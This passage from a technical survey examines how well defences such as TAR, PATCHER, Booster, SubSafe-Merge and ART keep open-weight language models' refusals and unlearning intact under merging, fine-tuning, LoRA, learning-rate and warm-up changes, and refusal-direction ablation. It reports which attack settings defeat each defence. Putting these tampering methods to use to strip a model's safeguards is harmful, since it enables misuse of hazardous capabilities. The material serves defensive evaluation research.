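The coefficient $\alpha$ corresponds to $a$ in the margin example. MergePrint first searches for an input $x$ that already makes the chosen word $y$ fairly likely in the simulated merge:

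$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; L\big(p_{\tilde\theta(0.3)}(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big) - 0.001\, L\big(p_{\theta_b}(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big).$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $p_\theta$ is the output distribution of the model with weights $\theta$. The subtracted term discourages inputs that also work on the base model, which would lead to false ownership claims. MergePrint then trains the owner's weights with a smaller coefficient:

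$$\min_{\theta_o} \; L\big(p_{\tilde\theta(0.1)}(\cdot \mid x^*),\, y\big).$$

This training takes only 18 update steps, since the choice of input has already lowered the loss.

The loss has no term for the unmerged model. In the margin example, a model that refuses at $a = 0.1$ also refuses at every larger share, because the margin rises steadily with $a$. The same reasoning may explain why one small coefficient is enough for MergePrint. In tests, smaller training coefficients consistently made the fingerprint more durable, while fingerprints trained with large coefficients tended to disappear when the owner's model had only a small share in the merge.

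Yamabe and colleagues put separate fingerprints into WizardMath-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, then merged both models with Vicuna-7B in four different proportions. Under TIES, the merged model always produced the right word for both fingerprints. Task arithmetic gave the same result except when WizardMath had a 10% share, when its fingerprint worked 93% of the time. Adding DARE made no difference. Fingerprints from two earlier methods, which did not simulate merging, almost vanished from two-model merges when the marked model's share was 50% or less.

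The researchers also merged WizardMath with up to six other Llama-2 derivatives in equal shares. The fingerprint persisted until they added the last model, Swallow-7B, which removed it from the TIES merge. Swallow had continued pretraining on Japanese text, and continued pretraining usually changes weights much more than instruction training does. Its larger changes may have decided the sign election, a step in TIES that MergePrint's simulation does not include.

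The fingerprint also survived some fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, but it is a much easier behaviour to preserve than refusal. It involves one input, and the model stops responding to it if roughly a fifth of the characters are wrong, whereas a refusal has to work for countless phrasings of a harmful request without spreading to harmless ones. Survival also depended on the type of output. After an equal merge of two models, single words survived every time, ten-word sentences survived 66% of the time and random strings never did. Researchers have also used worst-case merge simulation to make unwanted behaviour persist after a merge.

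### Applying the objective to refusals

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published method that trains refusals or values against simulated merges in this way. The closest work on merging is about ordinary skills. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied SAM to each model before merging. A broader simulation comes from Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAT*, whose objective is

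$$(1 - \lambda)\,L(\theta_0 + \tau) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_0 + \alpha\,\mu \odot \tau + \epsilon)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight on the simulated merge, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The random number $\alpha$ scales the model's own update. The mask $\mu$ removes random entries and enlarges the rest, as DARE does, and the noise $\epsilon$ stands in for the other models' updates. For language models, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.2 to 1 and the mask removes half of the entries it covers. One training step in four uses the simulated merge.

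Gu and colleagues trained seven models for seven different tasks, merged them, and averaged the scores over five merging methods.

| Model | Training | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 54.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SMAT | 56.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 62.9 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SMAT | 61.2 | 58.5 |

SMAT improved the merged models in both cases, although the smaller one still lost nearly 11 points in the merge. In that model, removing the noise from the simulation lowered the score by 2.1 points, more than removing the scaling (1.3) or the mask (1.1). SMAT also helped when only some of the models being merged were trained with it, which matters for a developer who cannot control how others train theirs.

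A developer could replace the task loss with a safety loss. The random scaling would then prepare refusals for dilution in a merge, but the noise would probably do little to protect them from a harmful model. Noise of the size SMAT uses has a total length of about 63 across a billion weights, but its typical component along any single direction is only 0.002, whereas an uncensored model's update can be concentrated in directions that reduce refusals.

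PATCHER, the defence that trains against reusable attack vectors, comes closer to simulating import. Its loss includes $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the task vector of a harmful fine-tuning run. Adding $\delta$ is the same arithmetic as merging in a harmful model at full strength. However, PATCHER's main tests used further fine-tuning rather than merges, and its simulation never scales down the alignment update. Sampling both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ would cover dilution and import, but it is unclear whether refusals trained that way would survive real merges.

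### Safety-aware merging

Most work on keeping merged models safe changes the merging procedure instead of the alignment training. These methods can help a user who wants a safe result, but they don't protect a developer against users who choose a different procedure.

Several merging methods treat alignment as one more update to combine. MergeAlign, from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), interpolates between a specialist model's update and an alignment update. It made medical and financial Llama 3 models substantially safer with little or no loss of specialist ability. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) combine models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and report gains of 2% to 5% over training one model on mixed data.

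The method in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from. Here merging helps safety because it dilutes only the fine-tuning update.

Ma and colleagues instead try to remove the unsafe part of a partner's update. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, compares the aligned model with a public copy whose refusal direction has been removed. The main directions of the difference form a "safety subspace", and the method deletes the part of the partner's update that lies in it. For Qwen merged with the uncensored model, this lowered the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 46% to 18%, and maths accuracy stayed at 80%. Under GCG, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 36%.

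That test favours the method, because the uncensored update was nearly identical to the one that defined the subspace. Another uncensored model had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, and only 0.1% of its update's energy lay in the subspace. Merging it into Qwen raised the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered it only to 45%. A filter built from one way of removing refusals can therefore miss an update that removes them differently. This result agrees with the earlier finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no separate linear subspace.

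## Fine-tuning that differs from the simulated kind

Defences against fine-tuning can fail when a user's training run differs from the kind they were designed for, much as SubSafe-Merge did little against a model that had lost its refusals in an unfamiliar way. TAR, PATCHER, Booster and invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) each prepare a model for one kind of run, or for an approximation of one that takes less compute. A user's run may use different data, more steps, a different learning rate or optimiser, or LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and it often differs in several of these ways at once. The developers tested some of these differences, and outside teams have since tested more and mostly found less protection.

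### How unfamiliar TAR's test attacks were

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR against attacks of 64 steps and then tested its biosecurity safeguard with 26 attacks of 500 steps. After these attacks, the model answered 35.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly on average, compared with 64.9% for a model protected with RMU, an earlier unlearning method. The attacks closed about 22% of the gap between guessing (25%) and the undefended model's score (70.5%) for TAR, and 88% for RMU. Results were similar for chemical security and cybersecurity, each tested with 24 attacks. TAR averaged 27.1% for chemical security and 28.6% for cybersecurity, compared with 46.0% and 42.2% for RMU.

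Eight times as many steps is a real extension, but most of the test attacks were otherwise close to the simulated ones. Twenty of the 26 used a collection of biology text that also appeared in the simulation, and only two used hazardous text absent from TAR's training. No attack had a higher learning rate than the simulated ones. Four used Adadelta or stochastic gradient descent at rates suited to AdamW. Those two optimisers normally need much higher rates, so these attacks may have barely changed the model.

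Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's protection varied under LoRA-type fine-tuning and in some attacks with an unfamiliar learning rate. They expected that developers could fix such gaps by adding the troublesome attacks to the simulation, and had some evidence for this. At first, 500-step attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous text raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 58.7%. After the team added 64-step versions to the simulation, the 500-step attacks raised it to only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

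The improvement in the average suggests that simulating one more attack also helped against others. But the first figure suggests that the defense may fail against an attack nobody has thought to include. A change in the mix was enough to defeat the earlier version, even though it had trained on the same hazardous text at the same learning rates.

### Unfamiliar data

ILU has the most encouraging results on unfamiliar data, although the data were harmless. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on six ordinary tasks, including maths, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. Forget quality during fine-tuning averaged 42% with RMU alone and 65% with ILU added. ILU's training penalty included only one of the six datasets, the maths problems, and adding more did not help.

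The protection was weaker against relearning attacks. These are a harder test because the model can relearn what it has lost from the data, as well as recover what remains. The 65% figure therefore applies to accidental damage. It is also an average over each training run, so the value at the end of a run could be lower.

For refusals, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested PATCHER while varying both parts of the attacker's data. Some tests replaced the BeaverTails answers, which PATCHER also uses for its simulated attacks, and others replaced the school maths problems. The table gives the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts.

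| Harmful data | Harmless data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Maths | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Maths | 55.6% | 57.5% | 34.6% |
| ToxicDPO | Maths | 57.5% | 58.5% | 48.1% |
| BeaverTails | General instructions | 48.8% | 70.7% | 42.8% |
| BeaverTails | Code instructions | 48.7% | 63.6% | 36.2% |

PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training falls from 30 percentage points on familiar harmful data to 21 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 9 on ToxicDPO. PKU-SafeRLHF comes from the same research group as BeaverTails, which may be why the advantage shrinks less there.

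The harmless data mattered just as much. When general instructions replaced the maths problems, the advantage shrank to 6 points, even though the harmful examples still came from BeaverTails. The PATCHER paper suggests that general instructions resemble harmful question answering more than maths does, and so interfere more with the safety training. If so, testing a defence with only maths problems as the harmless data will overstate its strength. Booster did worse than ordinary safety training in all five tests.

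TAR's refusal version also gained little resistance to fine-tuning on unfamiliar harmful data, here the ToxicDPO dataset. Even before this fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 31.4%, compared with 14.7% for the original model, so it was less safe to use unmodified.

### More data and more steps

PATCHER still worked well when the attacker's only change was to train for longer. Across a range of attack lengths, it reduced the attack success rate by 40% to 51% relative to ordinary safety training, depending on the prompts, and the difference persisted as the attack continued.

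Larger fine-tuning datasets were a bigger problem for PATCHER, whose protection was strongest with small datasets and weakened gradually as they grew. Averaged over the sizes tested, the relative reduction on the AdvBench prompts was 43%, compared with 67.5% in the default test with 1,000 examples. The PATCHER paper's explanation is that larger datasets make the gradients noisier, so the training paths vary more and are less like the simulated ones. By contrast, repeating a small dataset mostly pushes the model further in a direction the defender has already covered.

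TAR also held up well beyond its 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, another unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to reduce the loss to the level where the knowledge returns. But TAR's result depended on the order of the attacker's examples. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run and then varied widely between runs.

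### Other learning rates, optimisers and losses

An attacker can freely change the training settings, and small changes removed much of PATCHER's benefit. All its simulated attacks use the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of four examples. The next table again shows the attack success rate averaged over three sets of prompts. Each row changes one thing from the default test attack, which uses the same settings as the simulated attacks.

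| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 57.3% | 58.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.4% |
| Learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 70.2% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Muon optimiser | 7.1% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Batches of 8 | 37.4% | 45.6% | 31.3% |
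| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 39.8% | 65.0% | 28.0% |
| 20 warm-up steps | 38.9% | 55.6% | 23.9% |
| Preference training first | 46.8% | 62.2% | 44.6% |

Doubling the learning rate raised the attack success rate from 20.9% to 44.7% against PATCHER, but only from 51.1% to 57.3% against ordinary safety training. Switching to RMSProp had almost the same effect. Fine-tuning with Muon was a poor attack on every model at this setting, so it is a weak test of the defences.

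PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training in every row, but its advantage was 30 points in the default test and at most 16 in the others. Part of that drop may come from how the tests were run. Twenty warm-up steps should hardly matter in a run of 2,000, yet the rate for ordinary safety training was 12 points lower with them. The default figures are averages over five runs, while the others appear to be single runs, and something besides the named setting may also have differed.

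In the last row, the attacker uses DPO for the first 1,000 steps, training the model to prefer harmful answers to refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning for the remaining 1,000. PATCHER's advantage nearly disappears. With a different DPO setting, it did slightly worse than ordinary safety training (42.1% against 40.7%). PATCHER's simulated attacks only train the model to imitate harmful answers, so the model isn't trained to keep refusing when an attacker trains directly against its refusals. The probability of safe answers fell sharply after about 500 steps of DPO. An attack that began with 200 steps of unlearning the model's own refusals also did more damage to PATCHER (28.1%) than to ordinary safety training (21.3%).

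The PATCHER paper suggests simulating several learning rates, optimisers and losses in future versions. TAR's biosecurity version already simulates two learning rates, but its protection still varied when fine-tuning used a lower one, so it is unclear how many settings a developer would have to simulate.

### LoRA in place of full fine-tuning

A defence against full fine-tuning can fail against LoRA, even though LoRA changes the weights in a more restricted way. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in the first version of their TAR paper that LoRA largely broke the safeguard. The LoRA attack used the same data, learning rate and batch size as a full fine-tuning attack that TAR resisted much better.

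PATCHER also simulates only full fine-tuning. The table gives its results against LoRA, again as average attack success rates.

| LoRA rank | Learning rate | Ordinary safety training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $10^{-5}$ | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 32 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 67.5% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| 128 | $10^{-5}$ | 8.9% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| 128 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 73.9% | 74.2% | 63.3% |

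At the lower learning rate, LoRA training is so weak that even the ordinary model keeps most of its refusals, and the defences add no protection. At the higher rate, PATCHER lowers the attack success rate by 7 to 11 points and Booster by 5 points or not at all. Testing only the lower rate would therefore make all these models appear to resist LoRA.

These results also complicate the explanation that Booster fails because it was designed for LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. In the AntiDote experiments, which also used LoRA, Booster kept unsafe outputs below 14%. Its success seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the type of fine-tuning.

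### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how far such results depend on details of the evaluation. They attacked the released RepNoise and TAR models, making only small changes to the fine-tuning attacks that the original papers claimed these models could resist.

The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the attacker's data. The original RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order and generated answers without randomness, so every run gave the same result. They ran each attack five times with shuffled data. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

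They repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. In the original tests, two had failed completely and one had raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In five shuffled runs of each, every attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate reports of single runs.

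A single run is a poor measure of security because the attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found one reason TAR had looked so strong. A software library had ignored their random seeds and used a default seed, so their test attacks presented the data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, they claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps by 28 adversaries. After fixing the error and retraining the models, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and their main tests stop at 500.

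### Why a gentler attack worked better

Qi and colleagues also found that the choice of training software mattered. They kept the attack settings the same but switched from the original teams' code to a widely used Hugging Face trainer. The attacks became more reliable, and the model defended with RepNoise resisted them no better than the undefended model.

Changing the learning-rate schedule was even more effective against TAR. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. One of the original attacks on TAR had a warm-up of 30 steps and succeeded in only some runs. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline smoothly afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently.

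Fine-tuning a TAR model on hazardous text produces extremely large gradients in the first few steps, and the attacker's loss jumps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damage the model so badly that it then learns poorly. With a warm-up of 100 steps, the first update is about a hundredth of its full size, the jump mostly disappears and the loss falls smoothly towards zero. TAR's simulated attacks have no warm-up, so its training didn't include attacks that start with such small updates.

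This may also explain TAR's weakness to unfamiliar learning rates. The only such rate that Tamirisa and colleagues tested was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest simulated rate. TAR therefore appears to be weak at low rates, unlike the defence in the earlier two-parameter example, which failed against one oversized step. SEAM was also most vulnerable to the gentlest attack, but PATCHER was weaker at higher rates. A developer therefore cannot test only the most aggressive attack and assume that milder ones will be less dangerous.

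### Knowledge that was still there

Some of the attacks in the durability study used no harmful data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR on its retain set, the text covering knowledge that unlearning was supposed to preserve. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered. Since this text should not have taught the model the hazardous material, they conclude that TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the retain set appears to include text related to biology.

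Tamirisa and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they fine-tuned the biosecurity model on harmless economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology. However, they trained for two passes at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps at ten times that rate. Either the subject of the data or the strength of the training could explain the different results.

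RepNoise lost much of its protection after training on only 100 harmless examples, in tests with two different sets. One set taught the model an absolutely obedient persona. The other contained examples that earlier researchers had picked from the Alpaca instruction dataset because they damage safety. An ordinary user would be unlikely to assemble such a set by chance.

The first released TAR model showed hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored close to 25% when Qi and colleagues gave it bare multiple-choice questions, but over 45% when they put the same questions into the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material accidentally included in their retain data. A corrected model no longer had the problem, although Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

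Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In TAR's first version, 20 of the 28 adversaries were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which defeated the defence. Two failures have little effect on the average. If both LoRA attacks in the later set of 26 had restored the full 70.5% accuracy, the other 24 would have averaged 32.3%, and the two failures would have raised the average by only 3 points, to the reported 35.2%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is the relevant one.

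### Searching for the worst case

TamperBench, the test suite from Hossain and colleagues, follows this principle. It tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six fine-tune on harmful data, two fine-tune on harmless data, and one manipulates the model's internal activations while it runs. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate and number of steps. It keeps the result with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lower the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 10% of its starting value.

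Without that cap, the search can select badly damaged models. Full fine-tuning then took Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests that also contain a competing instruction, gave the highest score for 14 of them, with an average of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Preliminary tests of two larger models showed no sign that size protects them. Harmful LoRA training with 64 examples raised the score to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B.

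Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with a defence built in. Only TAR had a clearly lower worst-case score, about 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. Some of the difference may reflect lost ability, because the StrongREJECT score also measures how useful an answer is, and the TAR model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack. The cap on further accuracy loss is also very tight for such a weak model. It started with about 100 correct answers out of 560, so the search rejected any attack that reduced that number by more than about ten.

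Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered this score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The original settings may not suit newer models, and the PATCHER paper notes that several of these methods need careful tuning for each model size.

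The February 2026 version of TamperBench identified Triplet, a contrastive method that separates the model's activations for harmful and harmless text, as a leading alignment-stage defence. In the June version, which lists the method as CRL, Hossain and colleagues concluded that current alignment-stage defences largely fail under a systematic search. CRL scored 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model.

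### Defences tuned to a weak attack

The defences may have failed because they had poor settings or faced an attack far stronger than they were designed for. Hossain and colleagues tested both possibilities with Booster and a version of TAR. They created a weakened LoRA attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps, and used the search to find its most damaging form on each undefended model. They then searched for the defence settings that best resisted this attack, and attacked the resulting models with newly optimised versions of both the weakened and the full-strength attack.

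The tuning clearly helped against the weak attack in some cases. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences also usually reduced capability less than the default ones did.

Against the full-strength attack, no defence scored below 0.82, whether tuned or not. Booster on Qwen3-8B almost completely stopped one LoRA attack but had almost no effect on another with more steps and more harmful data. It protected only against attacks close to the one used for tuning.

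### Following the whole run

Most of these tests measure a model before and after fine-tuning. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning. It summarises the attack with a score called the tamper resistance integral, so researchers can compare models by how they degrade during it as well as by their final state.

A harmfulness score measured only at the end of fine-tuning does not show how long a model resisted. Suppose two models both score 0.8 after 1,000 steps, but the first jumps from 0 to 0.8 at step 50 and the second at step 900. Averaged over the run, their scores are 0.76 and 0.08. The second model resisted for 18 times as many steps, which is the kind of weak resistance that Rosati and colleagues define for an attacker with a limited budget. Tracking the run would also have revealed the early jump in loss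 that led Qi and colleagues to the warm-up attack.

The average also describes only one attack with one set of training settings, and for TAR a longer warm-up changed the whole curve. The average would have to be combined with a search like TamperBench's to find the settings under which a model degrades fastest.

### Defences built for weaker changes

One reply to these results is that many of the defences were never meant to stop a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues point out that several of them, including Booster and TAR, assume weaker threats than the full-strength attack. Despite their criticism, Qi and colleagues say that a safeguard can be useful even if it only reduces accidental damage, as long as its developers say so clearly. They compare such claims to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for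 15 minutes.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Most of ILU's unlearning survived fine-tuning on six harmless tasks. In TamperBench, CRL did nothing against malicious attacks but lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. For a well-meaning user who fine-tunes once with ordinary settings, an improvement of that size is worth having if the defence has few drawbacks.

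That reply is weaker for defences whose stated purpose is to stop misuse of open weights. TAR's claim covers only several hundred fine-tuning steps, but the 1,000-step attacks that broke it in some runs would take an attacker little more effort. The limit also has to specify the type of attack, because someone who has downloaded a model can choose LoRA or a longer warm-up as easily as the settings the developer tested.

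The reply is most convincing for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. The company can fix the optimiser, cap the learning rate and the number of steps, and screen out most harmful examples. It could then tune a defence such as Booster to the strongest attack its rules allow. A customer could still submit data that look harmless but are chosen to weaken refusals, so the company would need to include such data when it tunes and tests the defence.

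## Changes of a different kind from the one simulated

A company can set the rules for its own fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded a model can also quantize it, prune it, merge it or edit out its refusals, and can do several of these in a row. No developer can simulate every possible change, so it matters whether preparing a model for one kind of change also protects it against others.

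### Fine-tuning defences under refusal ablation

Kuo and colleagues tested this with refusal ablation, which edits the weights without training. They applied it to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: an undefended one, one trained with SEAM, which causes harmful training to damage the model, and one trained with TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit on three sets of harmful requests.

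| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave little protection, and its benefit on BeaverTails shrank as models got larger, from 30 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 12 at 8 billion. TAR did much better on BeaverTails, but models trained with it still answered most AdvBench requests. TAR's HarmBench result is doubtful because Kuo and colleagues also report 77% for what appears to be the same test.

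These rates count a request as answered if any of many variants of the edit produced a harmful answer. When the researchers chose one variant in advance, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM and only 6% for TAR, about the same as before the edit. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a determined attacker, who can try many variants once they have the weights.

As in TamperBench, part of TAR's advantage may come from lost ability. The TAR model scored 47% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68% for the undefended model. The advantage was also smaller in other experiments. In a second set-up with the same Llama model, ablation raised the rate to 83% with TAR and 99% without a defence. For the small model Gemma-3-1B, the rates were 76% with TAR and 93% without.

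Kuo and colleagues argue that developers of fine-tuning defences wrongly assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

### Adding ablation to the training objective

Kuo and colleagues then added the edit to the training loop, calling the method abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each step, ART removes the model's current refusal direction, using the variant of the edit that would help an attacker most. It then updates the original weights so that the edited model assigns lower probability to harmful answers. A separate loss trains the unedited model to keep giving safe answers. ART fits the general objective with refusal ablation as the simulated modification, except that it uses the worst variant instead of the average. Like TAR, it applies the gradient from the modified model directly to the original one.

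Kuo and colleagues summarise the reduction in attack success as 10% to 20%. This roughly matches the results for models that already had SEAM or TAR, where ART lowered the success of ablation by 16 to 21 points. For undefended models, the reduction was 34 points for Llama and 44 for Gemma, although the Gemma model began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. The next table shows the Llama experiment that measured both kinds of attack on BeaverTails.

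| Training | After fine-tuning attack | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The row for ART alone is the best evidence that developers must simulate each kind of change. Training against ablation made the model much harder to ablate but no harder to fine-tune. SEAM's row provides little evidence about transfer, because SEAM hardly resisted fine-tuning either in this experiment, so there was almost no protection to carry over. TAR's row is evidence against the need to simulate each kind of change, since simulating fine-tuning cut the success of fine-tuning by 26 points and the success of ablation by 16.

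Training may give some protection against a change without simulating it, but nothing else in these experiments worked as well against ablation as simulating it did. Even so, the best model still answered 65% of the requests after the edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Filtering the pretraining data can remove specific facts but not general skills.

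### Latent adversarial training

In March 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training for failures that a developer cannot foresee. The method trains a model to behave well while a worst-case shift disturbs its activations at a chosen layer:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest, $y$ is the desired answer to the prompt $x$, and $\rho$ limits the size of the shift $\delta$. Vaccine, which appeared a month earlier, uses a very similar calculation but shifts every layer.

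The method is appealing because many different causes act through the activations. A strange prompt, a rounding error and a weight edit in an early layer all shift the inputs to the later layers. A model that tolerates every shift up to size $\rho$ would therefore tolerate any of these causes that produces a shift within that limit. The argument doesn't cover changes to the later layers themselves, which alter $g_\theta$ as well as its input.

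Latent adversarial training gave no measurable protection against refusal ablation in one test, although ablation looks like a change it should handle. At any one layer, ablation shifts an activation $x$ only along the refusal direction $r$, by a distance of $|x \cdot r|$. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat after ablation. The version with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of 520 requests and the ordinary model refused 20.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The third version, trained with shifts to the input embeddings, before the first layer, refused 38.1%.

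The training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many, which would have made it harder to remove. They compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the two strongest directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the difference, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. A single direction therefore approximates refusal well, and removing it does more damage. The model resisted removal of directions computed from the other two versions better than those versions did, but anyone who has the weights can compute the model's own direction. One likely reason for the failure is that the training shifted activations at one early layer, whereas the ablation acted at every layer.

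Latent adversarial training did no better in unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. Under the most effective of six tampering attacks, accuracy on questions about that knowledge rose from 26% to 57% with RMU alone and from 32% to 64% with latent adversarial training added, so the attack reversed about the same amount of unlearning in both versions.

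Narrow training may explain part of this. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training aimed at particular harmful behaviours made a model safer but left it fairly vulnerable, because each round covered only one narrow way of misbehaving. Training on a varied set of activation shifts worked much better, and a small but varied set kept most of the benefit of the full one. The variety of simulated changes seems to matter more than their number. However, one of the two safety measures used the same full set of shifts, so the result is stronger evidence that variety helps against the kind of change simulated than that it helps against other kinds.

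### Protection that carried over

The results are more encouraging for PATCHER, which trains against reusable vectors from harmful fine-tuning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests it with three prompt attacks that leave the weights unchanged. GCG searches for text that makes the model comply, ICA puts examples of compliance in the prompt, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

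| Training | GCG | ICA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Vaccine | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| TAR | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Booster | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| PATCHER | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER matched or beat latent adversarial training, which was designed partly to defend against prompt attacks. PATCHER and the ordinary model trained equally long on the same safe answers, so extra safety training cannot explain PATCHER's advantage over that model. The suggested explanation is that training against large weight changes also makes the model less sensitive to shifts in how it represents a prompt.

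Simulating weight changes does not always bring this benefit. TAR also simulates fine-tuning, but it did worse than ordinary safety training against all three attacks, possibly because the TAR model was trained only briefly in these experiments. Vaccine also did worse, even though it shifts activations directly.

MergePrint seems to be another example. Yamabe and colleagues trained its fingerprint, a secret input that produces a chosen word, to survive simulated merges. The fingerprint also worked every time after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction data, after 8-bit quantization, and after pruning up to half the weights, but it disappeared at 60% pruning.

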